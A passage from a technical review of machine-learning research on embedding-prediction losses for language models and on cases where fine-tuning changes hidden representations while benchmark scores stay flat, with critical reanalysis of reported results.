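None of these methods trains on the embedding loss alone. Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, explain why that would be risky for text. If a network predicts a single vector $g$ for a hidden target $z$ from a context $c$, its expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert g - z\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert g - \mathbb{E}[z \mid c]\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Var}(z \mid c)$$

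A better predictor can reduce the first part, but the second falls only if the embeddings change. Suppose the word after "She ordered a cup of" is equally likely to be "tea" or "coffee", with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). The best guess is the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), and its squared error is 0.5 whichever word comes. Training can remove that error by giving both words the same embedding, but then the embeddings no longer distinguish them. The problem is smaller for images, because neighbouring patches constrain a missing piece much more tightly than the preceding words constrain the next one.

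Dinh and Vo trained a BERT-type model with such a loss on five different samples of 100,000 sentences. In every run, effective rank ended near 1 and almost all embeddings pointed the same way.

A loss on token predictions counteracts this. Text continues differently after "tea" and "coffee", so merging their hidden states makes the predictions worse. LLM-JEPA and Semantic Tube Prediction keep the next-token loss, while DLLM-JEPA and BERT-JEPA keep a loss for predicting masked tokens. Dinh and Vo point out that LLM-JEPA and DLLM-JEPA both add the embedding loss to a token-prediction loss, which serves as a generative anchor. Their analysis assumes squared error and freely masked words, whereas LLM-JEPA uses cosine similarity and its two views nearly determine each other. Still, when Huang and colleagues gave the next-token loss a weight of zero, the model trained with LLM-JEPA produced only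 empty answers. Exact match was 45.8% when the next-token loss had a tenth of the embedding loss's weight, and 70.4% when the two weights were equal.

The anchor also makes the task score less likely to change, because it keeps the token predictions roughly the same while the second loss changes the hidden states.

### Where exact match rose

Huang and colleagues nevertheless found that LLM-JEPA scored higher than tuned ordinary fine-tuning in every comparison they tabulated. The table gives averages over five seeds, with standard deviations. NL-RX-SYNTH pairs regular expressions with machine-written descriptions, and NL-RX-TURK uses human rewordings of those descriptions. The metric is exact match on the final number for GSM8K and execution match for Spider.

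| Model | Benchmark | Ordinary fine-tuning | LLM-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | NL-RX-SYNTH | 57.3 ± 5.3 | 71.5 ± 1.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | NL-RX-TURK | 22.5 ± 1.9 | 30.9 ± 1.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 32.4 ± 0.6 | 36.4 ± 0.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Spider | 47.5 ± 2.4 | 50.6 ± 2.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | HellaSwag | 69.4 ± 1.0 | 70.5 ± 1.2 |
| OpenELM-1.1B | NL-RX-SYNTH | 12.1 ± 1.8 | 25.4 ± 2.4 |
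| Gemma-2-2B | NL-RX-SYNTH | 33.7 ± 3.2 | 43.1 ± 2.6 |
| OLMo-2-1B | NL-RX-SYNTH | 87.1 ± 0.4 | 87.5 ± 0.3 |

The smallest gains are doubtful. Huang and colleagues first chose the best of four learning rates for ordinary fine-tuning, then tried 20 combinations of $k$ and $\lambda$ for LLM-JEPA and reported the best. If all 20 were equally good, with independent errors, the highest average score would exceed the true average by about 1.9 standard errors. That excess is 0.2 points for OLMo, where the reported gain is 0.4, and 1.0 for HellaSwag, where the reported gain is 1.1. For Llama on NL-RX-SYNTH, the excess is at most about two points, so it can't explain a gain of 14.

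Another group has since reproduced the largest gain. Pu, Fan and Lian (2026), in *ER-JEPA*, ran both methods on NL-RX-SYNTH with the same five seeds and the same amount of computation. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 53.6% and LLM-JEPA scored 68.8%. They used LLM-JEPA as the baseline for their own method, so they had no reason to overstate its score.

Pu and colleagues' method, which stores past training pairs and repeats them later, scored 83.7%. A control that applied the extra embedding loss to the current examples, with no stored pairs, scored 81.2%. They report no run that adds the repetition to ordinary fine-tuning, so the gain may not require the embedding loss, and the score is weak evidence about hidden states.

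Semantic Tube Prediction did better than LLM-JEPA in its creators' comparisons. On NL-RX-SYNTH, it matched ordinary fine-tuning on the full training set while using a sixteenth of the training pairs and making proportionally more passes through them.

In one LLM-JEPA experiment, ordinary fine-tuning and LLM-JEPA had overlapping next-token loss curves, but their exact-match scores were 51.95% and 71.10%. Huang and colleagues conclude that the embedding loss must explain the gap. It probably does, but the two models' token predictions must also differ somewhat, since greedy decoding depends only on them. The average loss can easily hide such differences. Suppose a model goes wrong only at the end token of a 20-token answer, giving it a probability of 0.45 and an extra token 0.55. Swapping the two probabilities lowers the average loss by only 0.01 but makes the answer correct.

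The size of a gain also depends on where the model starts. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights. LLM-JEPA raised exact match from 6.1% to 7.5% with matrices of rank 32, and from 50.2% to 72.4% with rank 512. Under the $p^L$ formula with 20-token answers, accuracy per token would have risen by 0.9 points at rank 32 and 1.8 points at rank 512. The exact-match gain was 16 times as large at rank 512, although the per-token gain was only twice as large.

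The choice of test items has a similar effect. In the experiments by Pu and colleagues, LLM-JEPA's advantage was 1.5 points on expressions of up to 10 tokens and 23.2 points on those longer than 20. A benchmark with only short expressions would have shown little benefit from the method.

OLMo may have been close to a ceiling. The 1B and 7B versions both scored about 87% after ordinary fine-tuning, and Pu and colleagues' best runs, with a different model, also stopped below 87%. Since such different models level off at about the same score, the description may not determine the exact wording of the remaining items. Huang and colleagues don't report how far OLMo's hidden states moved, so its nearly flat score is not evidence that the metric is insensitive to changes in them.

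### Stopping in the right place

Pu and colleagues sorted the errors of ordinary fine-tuning by length. On the 2,000 test items, an average of 718 wrong answers were longer than the reference, 168 had the right length but the wrong content, and about three were too short. LLM-JEPA corrected 379 of the long answers, 35 of those with the right length, and almost none of the short ones. Over 90% of its corrections were to answers that were too long.

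LLM-JEPA correctly answered at least 414 items that the ordinary model got wrong, but its net gain was only about 302, so it must have missed at least 112 that the ordinary model got right. More than a quarter of the items changed between right and wrong, although the score rose by 15 points.

Nam found the same pattern on Django, a benchmark for writing lines of Python code, in a single run with the model LLaDA-8B:

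| Answer | Ordinary fine-tuning | DLLM-JEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 34.4% | 56.3% |
| Correct code, then surplus text | 29.8% | 11.3% |
| Wrong code | 35.8% | 32.4% |

Exact match rose by 21.9 points, of which 18.5 came from cleaner stopping and 3.4 from better code. That total is optimistic because Nam chose the settings separately for each task; with one fixed setting for all tasks, the gain was 11.4 points. Measured by prefix match, which ignores surplus text, and with four worked examples in the prompt, the gain averaged only 0.2 points over three seeds.

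Nam suggests that predicting embeddings gives the model extra information about what comes next, which helps it stop where the answer ends. The second model, Dream-7B, doesn't fit this explanation. In one run on Django, its exact match fell from 12.1% to 7.9% because it more often added extra text after the answer, while its prefix match rose. Exact match reflected the change in how each model stopped, but anyone who read it as a measure of coding ability would have drawn opposite conclusions about the method from the two models.

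Huang and colleagues switched from exact match to prefix match when models failed to stop generating. This happened with a 1B model they trained from random weights on the regular expressions, and with Llama-3.1-8B, whose performance collapsed after fine-tuning. Under prefix match, LLM-JEPA raised the 1B model's score from 54.4% to 60.6% and the 8B model's from 35.8% to 63.6%, although the last figure has a standard deviation of 16.8 points. If exact match was near zero for the 8B model both with and without LLM-JEPA, it missed a large improvement in how the answers began. But prefix match also accepts real mistakes. If the reference is `.*[0-9]`, for lines that end in a digit, prefix match accepts `.*[0-9].*`, which matches any line that contains a digit.

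Some references in NL-RX-SYNTH end in `.*` and others in `.*.*`, which match the same strings. In *Semantic Tube Prediction*, Huang and colleagues report exact match for each group:

| Reference ends in | Semantic Tube | Ordinary fine-tuning | LLM-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| `.*` | 88.5% | 29.9% | 68.9% |
| `.*.*` | 68.0% | 28.0% | 32.0% |

The paper presents this as evidence that Semantic Tube Prediction preserves diversity, while LLM-JEPA favours the ending that is 35 times as common in the training data. The percentages in the second row probably come from very few test items. All three are multiples of 4, which fits a test set of 25, and LLM-JEPA and ordinary fine-tuning would then differ by one answer. Functional match wouldn't distinguish the two endings.

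### How closely hidden-state measures tracked the score

LLM-JEPA greatly changed the relation between text and code embeddings. Huang and colleagues subtracted each code embedding from the matching text embedding and computed the singular values of the resulting matrix. They also fitted a linear map from text embeddings to code embeddings and recorded its error.

| Model | Average of the 100 largest singular values | Error of the best linear map |
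|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 310.7 | 3,953 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 341.8 | 3,035 |
| LLM-JEPA, $k = 1$ | 94.8 | 4.47 |
| LLM-JEPA, $k = 0$ | 16.8 | 4.04 |

They conclude that the relation became nearly linear and suggest that this may explain the higher accuracy. But the error isn't scaled by how much the code embeddings vary, so it would also be small if those embeddings had all become nearly identical.

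The two LLM-JEPA versions make the explanation less convincing. Their singular values differ by a factor of more than five, but their accuracies were 71.5% with $k = 1$ and 70.4% with $k = 0$, a gap well within the variation between seeds. This comparison is uncertain because one of the paper's tables labels the 70.4% as a $k = 1$ result. A very small weight on the embedding loss ($\lambda = 0.01$) also gave most of the benefit, with a score of 66.8% compared with 57.3% without that loss.

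Semantic Tube Prediction also raised accuracy, but its raw singular values look like those of ordinary fine-tuning. They resemble LLM-JEPA's only after every difference vector is scaled to the same length. Small raw singular values therefore can't be necessary for the gain.

Huang and colleagues also varied the weight of the loss, $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ rose from 0 to 0.08, the path loss fell from about 1.4 to 0.6, while next-token loss stayed level. The average turn fell from roughly 114 degrees to 66, which is much straighter but still far from a straight line. At the starting value of 1.4, the ordinary model's hidden states were closer to unrelated points than to Brownian motion, the random walk to which Huang and colleagues compare them. Three unrelated points around a common centre give a cosine of about −0.5 and a loss of 1.5. The steps of a random walk are independent, so their average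 cosine is 0 and the loss would be 1.

Accuracy on NL-RX-SYNTH peaked at $\lambda = 0.02$ and was only slightly lower at 0.08. The path loss fell roughly linearly with $\log \lambda$ over the tested range, so the path kept straightening after accuracy had stopped rising. The extra straightening may have had no effect on the answers, or it may have corrected some and made about as many others wrong. Huang and colleagues don't report how many answers changed between these settings, so the similar scores support neither explanation over the other.

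Pu and colleagues compared embeddings and answers item by item, for one seed. LLM-JEPA still made mistakes after its embedding loss had levelled off, even on items whose two embeddings had a cosine similarity close to 1. Their own method had slightly lower similarities but more correct answers. In this case, exact match showed a difference that the hidden-state measure did not.

Drift had the same weakness in Nam's experiments. On Django, DLLM-JEPA's average drift was 0.99 times that of ordinary fine-tuning, yet exact match differed by 21.9 points in the single run described above. On NL-RX, the ratio was 0.94, and functional match rose by 2.6 points. Drift clearly increased only on GSM8K, to 1.36 times the ordinary value with faster training and 3.60 times with slower training. LLaDA's effective rank barely changed, staying between 41 and 44 before fine-tuning and after either method.

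Accuracy on GSM8K rose too. In the slower setting, it rose from 65.2% to 67.1% on average, with gains of 2.4, 2.9 and 0.3 points for the three seeds. In the faster setting, Nam's main result is a rise from 42.6% to 61.3% for one seed, but the average over three seeds went from 55.1% to 58.1%. If the main result is one of those three runs, as the reported spread suggests, DLLM-JEPA averaged about five points below ordinary fine-tuning on the other two.

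### Flat scores

None of these papers reports a clear case in which the embedding loss changed the hidden states but exact match on the trained task stayed flat. The flat scores they report come from other benchmarks. The lack of such a case may partly reflect selection, because the researchers were introducing new methods and tuned them for accuracy.

*BERT-JEPA* contains the clearest example of an insensitive benchmark. Before the extra training, XLM-RoBERTa gave nearly every sentence the same embedding. Unrelated sentences had a cosine similarity of about 0.99, and a single direction accounted for 78% of the variance. Afterwards, that direction accounted for 34%, and the similarity of unrelated sentences had fallen to between 0.31 and 0.68, while that of translations remained above 0.95.

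The five-seed average on GLUE, a collection of English tasks, rose only slightly, from 88.07 to 88.64, when Gillin and colleagues put sentences in two languages side by side in each training input, and to 88.12 when both sentences were in the same language. On MLQA, which asks the model to find an answer in a passage, the two-language version did about as well as the original when the passage and question were in the same language, but its token F1 was much higher when the languages differed. The intervention had changed the model's behaviour, but the scores on GLUE and same-language MLQA largely did not reflect this change.

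How the model is fitted to each test helps explain this. For GLUE, Gillin and colleagues fine-tune the model again on each task with a new linear layer, which can adapt to a rearranged representation just as a new probe can. In the cross-lingual tests, they fit the model to English only, so its success in other languages depends on where the hidden states for those languages lie relative to the English ones.

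It is less certain that the embedding loss caused the improvement. The baseline was the original XLM-RoBERTa, which had no extra training on translations, and that training also included ordinary masked-word prediction. Results on XNLI, which tests in 15 languages whether one sentence follows from another, suggest that the data was part of the cause. The version with one language per input gained 5.2 points in Swahili, for which the team had added a special data set, and an average of 0.03 points in the other 14 languages. Its embeddings had spread out as much as the other version's, so in those 14 languages a large change in geometry came with almost no change in average accuracy.

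Nam's MMLU result is harder to interpret. In the slower GSM8K setting, where drift was 3.60 times the ordinary value, DLLM-JEPA scored 57.5% on MMLU, ordinary fine-tuning 57.9% and the original model 57.4%. On the 500-question test, the two methods differed by two questions. If 50 answers had flipped at random, the net change would typically have been about seven questions, so a two-question difference is compatible with many flips.

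The extra drift may also have been harmless. Loss on Wikipedia text differed from the original model's by only 0.0017 after DLLM-JEPA and 0.0004 after ordinary fine-tuning, although each figure comes from one run. The drift may have been small in absolute terms, because 3.60 is a ratio and the slower setting used about a seventh of the usual learning rate.

Nam describes the combination of larger drift and less forgetting as a dissociation between geometry and function. But across ten runs of each method, drift correlated with forgetting, measured as the increase in loss on Wikipedia text. The correlation was 0.94 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.75 for DLLM-JEPA, a difference that was not statistically significant ($p = 0.16$). A list of the MMLU questions on which the two models disagreed would have shown more about the effect of the extra drift than the average score does.

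## Studies in which internal change and output scores came apart

Ordinary training, with no loss on hidden states, can also change a model's internals while its output score stays flat. In most of the studies that report this, another measure of the output did change, so the flat score was too coarse to detect the difference. A few studies instead found that outputs changed quickly while the hidden states hardly changed.

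### Refusal rates and the shape of hidden states

In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on assistant answers that people had preferred. They trained one copy of each model on examples of helpfulness, one on examples of avoiding harm and one on both. At regular checkpoints they ran a fixed set of prompts through the model and recorded the last token's hidden state at several layers. The 250 harmful prompts, for example, gave a cloud of 250 points at each layer.

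Persistent homology describes the shape of such a cloud. It connects every two points whose distance is at most $\varepsilon$ and tracks the separate pieces and loops that form and vanish as $\varepsilon$ grows from zero. For example, four points at the corners of a square with sides of length 1 start as four separate pieces. When $\varepsilon$ reaches 1, the sides join them into a single piece that encloses a loop. When $\varepsilon$ reaches about 1.41, the diagonals connect as well, which fills in the loop. A barcode records each piece or loop as a bar that runs from the distance where it appears to the distance where it vanishes. Rotating the cloud doesn't change its barcode, as with CKA, and the barcode doesn't depend on which input produced which point, as with effective rank.

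Malhotra and colleagues measured how much the loops' bars changed from one checkpoint to the next. In all four models, most of the change came early in training. Yet in the three base models, which had no previous training as assistants, the refusal rate on harmful prompts stayed near 2–3%. It rose only in Phi-3-mini, which already followed instructions, reaching 8% to 40% depending on the training data.

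The refusal test used only 60 prompts, so a rate of 2–3% means one or two refusals. Doubling the true rate from 2.5% to 5% would have raised the expected number from 1.5 to 3, a difference well within chance variation.

The refusal rate stayed flat, but the models' next-token probabilities changed from checkpoint to checkpoint. This change was measured with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if two probability distributions are identical and largest if they have no outcome in common. In five of the nine runs with a reported comparison, the loops changed fastest one checkpoint (five training steps) before the probabilities did. In the other four, both changed fastest at the same checkpoint. The hidden states and the output probabilities therefore changed at almost the same time.

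Two of the study's other claims are less well supported. Malhotra and colleagues conclude that the representation was still reorganising because the loops kept changing after simpler measures, such as the movement of the cloud's centre, had soon returned to baseline. But a cloud of random points of the same size contains about 238 loops, so small random movements might alter many of them without meaningful reorganisation. They also report that the three kinds of training data produced different topological signatures. However, with three seeds per kind, the early trajectories were statistically indistinguishable, and the differences at the end of training are based on one run per kind.

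### The same accuracy after different histories

Comparing a model with an earlier version does not show whether the two would become alike with more training. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, tested this with small image networks that recognise handwritten digits. Both networks in each pair started from identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other did the reverse. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same order.

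Of 20 pairs of networks, 16 reached a point where both networks were at least 97% accurate and their accuracies differed by at most 0.2 percentage points. At that point, their CKA dissimilarity (one minus CKA, averaged over two layers) was still 0.139, and the paired networks gave different answers for 3.06% of images. In five pairs that trained together for 50,000 updates, the dissimilarity was 0.190 at the end, so there was no sign that the difference was disappearing.

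After 10,000 shared updates, the two groups of networks had average error rates of 1.40% and 1.52%, and the average disagreement was 2.74%. That is close to the maximum possible for such accurate networks, because the error rates add up to only 2.91%. If these figures come from the same test images, both networks in a pair were wrong on at most about 0.17% of images, so they made nearly the same number of mistakes but on almost entirely different images. A list of flips would have shown this without access to the hidden states.

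Mutlu also trained new linear probes on the frozen networks. With 50 labelled images per digit, probes on the networks that had learned 0 to 4 first were 0.58 points more accurate. With 500 images per digit, the gap was 0.09 points, and an equivalence test placed it within half a point. The two representations thus contained nearly the same information about the digits, but probes needed fewer examples to extract it from the networks that had learned 0 to 4 first. The evidence for the small-sample gap is modest, since 50 images per digit was the only one of four sample sizes to give a conventionally significant difference ($p = 0.027$), though the result held when Mutlu repeated the test with other starting weights for the probes.

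Splitting the digits into two groups was not necessary to produce a difference. The dissimilarity was 0.162 in five pairs of networks that learned upright and rotated versions of all ten digits in opposite orders. The study did not include pairs that learned the tasks in the same order but saw the images in a different sequence, so we can't tell how much of the 0.139 comes from task order and how much from ordinary variation between training runs. The networks are also tiny by current standards.

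Related evidence comes from *Fresh in memory* (2025), which fine-tuned a language model in six stages and recorded its hidden states for test prompts from each stage. In each of four runs, the average hidden states for the six stages lay along a straight line in the order of training. The model could also use this information about training order directly, so a suitable question could reveal it in the output.

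*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found that Qwen-3B and Mistral-7B had similar accuracy on the reasoning benchmark BBH but very different internal metrics. These models differ in size and come from different developers, so some internal difference is unsurprising. Mutlu's pairs are more informative because the models in each pair share their starting weights and final training data.

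### Smooth loss and uneven geometry

Continuous metrics such as next-token loss can also miss internal changes. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) followed OLMo and Pythia models through pretraining. Loss fell almost steadily, but the effective rank of the last-layer hidden states, computed from squared singular values, collapsed while the learning rate was still rising, then grew two- to threefold, and then shrank again.

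The models' abilities also changed during these phases. During the expansion, the Pythia models' probabilities moved closer to the frequencies of short word sequences in the training data. This similarity peaked towards the end of the expansion, then levelled off or declined slightly. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved in both later phases. Accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model must produce a fact itself, rose mostly during the final contraction. Benchmark scores therefore showed a transition that was hard to see in the average loss.

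Li and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a small linear model trained with the same kind of loss. The model first separated the most common tokens, then spread out its hidden states as its predictions became more confident, and learned rare tokens last. Because it had fewer dimensions than tokens, it had to reuse existing directions for the rare tokens, and the strongest directions grew fastest, so effective rank fell while the predictions were still improving. This contraction disappeared when all tokens were equally common or when there were enough dimensions for every token.

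The connection between effective rank and ability is less clear. When Li and colleagues removed the ten strongest directions from Pythia-1B's hidden states, SciQ accuracy went from 83.8% to 84.9%. When they kept only those ten, accuracy fell to 22.5%. They take this as a reason to measure all directions together, as effective rank does. But effective rank depends heavily on the strongest directions, so it could change a lot without affecting SciQ accuracy. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational.

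They also followed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model through later training. Effective rank rose during ordinary fine-tuning and training on human preferences, but fell during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a program can check. They measured the effect of this last stage on the model's answers with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the trained model did better than its predecessor at $k = 16$ but worse at $k = 256$, so testing only at $k = 16$ would have missed the decline.

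### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

A model may also carry a readable trace of its fine-tuning even on text that has nothing to do with the training topic. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that researchers had trained on narrow material, such as false facts about baking cakes or risky financial advice. They ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through each model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the change in the middle layer's hidden state at each of the first five positions:

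$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h'_{i,j} - h_{i,j}\big)$$

Averaging the changes across texts cancels those specific to one text and leaves those that all the texts share. Minder and colleagues then used two methods to translate the averaged vector into words. They inserted it into a prompt designed to make the model name the corresponding token, and they added an enlarged copy of it at every position while the model wrote. For the model trained on cake recipes, the first method gave words such as "Culinary". With the second, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with a recipe.

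To test how much this revealed, they asked an AI agent to work out what each model's fine-tuning had been about. The agent could question the model before and after fine-tuning:

| What the agent had | Broad topic identified | Grade of at least 4 out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Results from the hidden states, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Results from the hidden states, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

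Like a benchmark score, this tests what an evaluator can learn from outputs alone. The agent's advantage also came partly from outputs, because it could read the text that the model wrote with the enlarged vector added. Without the enlargement, the change was usually too small to show in ordinary conversation, except in models trained to play a word-guessing game, which revealed the game openly.

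The trace measurably affected normal outputs. Minder and colleagues replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's hidden state along $\bar\delta$ with the original model's value. Loss on the fine-tuning documents rose, so the change had helped there. Loss on unrelated text fell in Qwen and Llama models, so the change had slightly hurt predictions on that text. In Gemma 3 1B, loss on unrelated text rose slightly, but replacing the values along control directions also raised it.

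They attribute the trace to overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training documents weakened the trace substantially. With equal amounts of both, no agent averaged a grade above 2, although some models also learned the false facts less well. Broad training as a chat assistant left little or no trace. The 91% success rate therefore applies to unusually narrow training and shouldn't be taken as typical of fine-tuning.

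### Outputs that change before the representation

A model that stops giving a certain kind of answer may still have the knowledge behind it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, using an artificial language in which every symbol expands into one of several equivalent pairs of lower-level symbols. They trained small transformers on the whole language, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of the expansion rules.

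The models soon stopped using the deleted rules, which fell from half of the rules in generated text to almost none. The models' hidden states barely changed at this stage. Replacing a permitted expression earlier in the text with an equivalent deleted one left the hidden state used to predict the last token nearly the same. The models could still interpret the deleted rules when reading them and predict the correct continuation.

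After far more fine-tuning, this ability deteriorated as well. The hidden states began to represent deleted expressions as if they had a different meaning. The rate of deleted rules in generated text could not reflect this change because it was already close to zero. But the change did appear in another output measure, the loss on permitted continuations after deleted expressions, which rose at about the same time. In this experiment, the rate of deleted rules first changed while the representation stayed intact, then stayed near zero while the representation decayed.

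The two stages also depend differently on the learning rate $\eta$. The optimiser, Adam, changes each weight by roughly $\eta$ per step. If the steps keep pointing the same way, the distance after $t$ steps is about $\eta t$. If their directions are random, it is about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The time needed to travel a given distance is therefore

$$t_{\text{consistent}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{random}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta^2}$$

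With a third of the learning rate, the model should take three times as long to suppress the deleted rules, and its representation of them should take nine times as long to decay. The experiments matched both predictions. This suggests that training consistently pushed the model towards the permitted rules, while random variation between batches slowly wore away the unused ones.

Luo and colleagues could also stop the decay, which they did in some runs by gently pulling the weights back towards their pre-fine-tuning values. The deleted rules still disappeared from the output just as quickly and stayed rare, but with a strong enough pull, a probe could read their meaning throughout the run. Without the pull, the probe's accuracy eventually fell. Tests of the generated text alone would have shown almost no difference between the models trained with and without the pull.

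The results were similar for a transformer that had learned English and French and then continued training on English alone. It almost stopped writing French well before 100 steps, but its representation of French began to deteriorate only after about 100. The model recovered French immediately if French returned to the training data before that point, but relearned it much more slowly if it returned later. The paper calls this separation between output and representation a general phenomenon of fine-tuning. That seems premature, because in its only test on existing large language models, Qwen2.5-Coder at two sizes, the effect appeared "in limited cases".

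A score can also improve without a matching change in the internal measure. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a model's pass@1 on mathematics problems from 58.0% to 61.3%. Pass@256 also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%, unlike in the Llama model that Li and colleagues studied. Probes for three kinds of error in the reasoning steps performed about equally well at all 13 checkpoints. The same method did detect a change at the output, which makes the flat probe result more credible. But the hidden states could have changed in ways that probes for these three kinds of error don't detect.

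### Drift and forgotten facts

Internal drift sometimes accompanies a loss of ability that the score on the training task doesn't show. The April 2026 paper *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer short questions about facts, some already familiar to the model and others new. The test also included familiar facts that were not in the training data, and a wrong answer about one of these counted as a hallucination.

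| Training | Familiar facts in training | New facts in training | Familiar facts left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar facts only | 99.9% | none | 95.8% |
| Familiar and new facts | 99.0% | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| The same, attention weights only | 94.6% | 1.0% | 93.1% |

Between the first two rows, accuracy on the familiar training facts differs by less than one point, while accuracy on the facts left out differs by almost 18 points. The damage therefore came from learning new facts, and learning to answer in the required format did little harm.

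In one experiment, researchers taught a language model which countries invented places were in. Some places had realistic names such as "Bergadena", made from parts of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers. The model learned both kinds perfectly. After training on a million new facts, its accuracy on familiar facts left out of the training fell by 39 points when the new places had realistic names, but by no more than four points when they had identifiers.

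Drift followed the same pattern. On the untrained facts, it rose to about 5% within the first pass through the data, whatever the names looked like. It then stayed there for random identifiers but kept rising to about 11% for realistic names. The first 5% of drift was therefore almost harmless, and only the further rise came with substantial forgetting. We could infer little about a model's accuracy from a drift of 5% without knowing its cause.

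The experiment also had two intermediate kinds of name. Similarity here is the cosine between the invented places and real cities in the original model's last layer, and each model learned 10,000 new facts:

| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on untrained facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
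| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The paper explains this with a simple model of memory. Each place has a key vector $k$, and the model finds its country by comparing the key with stored associations. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece changes the logit of "Greece" for Milan by an amount proportional to

$$k_{\text{Bergadena}} \cdot k_{\text{Milan}}$$

The change is larger when the keys are more similar. The model gets Milan wrong once the logit of "Greece" exceeds that of "Italy", so facts with a small margin between the two logits are the most vulnerable. This explains the order of the rows in the table, but it doesn't predict exactly how many points the score should drop for each kind of name. The similarities come from the original model, so they help predict forgetting before fine-tuning.

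### An earlier result from image classifiers

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) is an influential precedent for the idea that fine-tuning can damage a representation outside the training task. It compared two ways of adapting pretrained image networks: full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, and linear probing, which trains only a new final layer and leaves the representation unchanged. Full fine-tuning had higher average accuracy on new images of the same kind as the training images (85.1% against 82.9%), but lower accuracy on different kinds of image, such as photographs after training on sketches (59.3% against 66.2%). Testing only on images like the training images would therefore have favoured the method that generalised less well.

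A network with two inputs is enough to show how this happens. Suppose the correct output is $x_1 + x_2$ and the network computes

$$\hat y = v\,(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2)$$

Pretraining has found the ideal values $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, and only the final weight $v$ is missing. $x_2$ is 0 in all the training examples. Linear probing finds $v = 1$, which is right for every input.

Full fine-tuning starts from $v = 0$ and adjusts $v$ and $b_1$ together. It never changes $b_2$, because the input to $b_2$ is always 0 in training and gives no gradient. With very small steps, $b_1^2 - v^2$ stays at 1, and training stops when $vb_1 = 1$, which gives $v \approx 0.79$ and $b_1 \approx 1.27$. The output is exactly right for (1, 0) but is 0.79 instead of 1 for (0, 1). The training score is perfect in both cases, so the difference appears only on an input from outside the training data.

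This explanation suggests finding a good final layer first and then fine-tuning everything. In the example, training would start at $v = 1$ with no error, so it would change nothing. In the experiments, the two-step method scored 85.7% on familiar kinds of image and 68.9% on different ones, better than either step alone. In one animal data set, it moved the hidden representation about a twentieth as far as ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning moved the representation of familiar kinds of image slightly further than that of different ones (0.0188 compared with 0.0167). This agrees with the theory, although the difference is small.

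Later work on language models has looked for the same connection. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) introduced a method that usually keeps a model's average hidden state closer to its original position than standard fine-tuning does. Comparing averages would miss changes in individual hidden states that leave the average unchanged. *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts* (2026) compared how models of program code represent familiar and unfamiliar software. In a case where accuracy on unfamiliar software had declined, the alignment between the two sets of representations in CodeBERT's last layer was about 0.917 after fine-tuning, down from 0.975 in the original model. Where accuracy hadn't declined, the measurements for familiar and unfamiliar software remained nearly the same. This association comes from a limited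 set of models and doesn't show that the change in representation caused the loss of accuracy.

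## Whether a change that no score registers matters

When fine-tuning clearly changes a model's hidden states but the benchmark score stays put, it is tempting to conclude that the score missed something. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Fine-tuning changed the representation.
2. The task metric stayed flat.
3. The change affects something that the metric should measure.
4. Therefore the metric is blind to the change.

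Researchers have usually measured only the first two steps, so the third is easy to leave out, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. Two fine-tuned copies of a model could have the same drift and the same score. In the first copy, later weights compensate exactly for the change, so the model's output is unchanged on every possible input. The second copy has lost part of the ability that the benchmark should measure, but the benchmark's questions happen not to test that part. The two measurements can't distinguish these copies, but only the second has a change that the metric should have detected.

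A flat score is in fact some evidence that the change doesn't matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all fine-tuning runs with large drift affect the tested ability. The score stays flat in 95% of the runs without an effect and in 30% of the runs with one. Among the runs with a flat score, the share with an effect is then

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.30}{0.5 \times 0.30 + 0.5 \times 0.95} = 0.24$$

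The flat score has lowered the probability of an effect from 50% to 24%. With a much less sensitive benchmark, which stays flat in 90% of the runs with an effect, the probability would be 49%, so the flat score would be almost no evidence. A flat score doesn't make an effect more likely in either case. Nam's DLLM-JEPA result showed 3.60 times the ordinary drift and a nearly level MMLU score, but we would need further evidence to conclude that MMLU fails to detect that drift.

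### Evidence that a change matters

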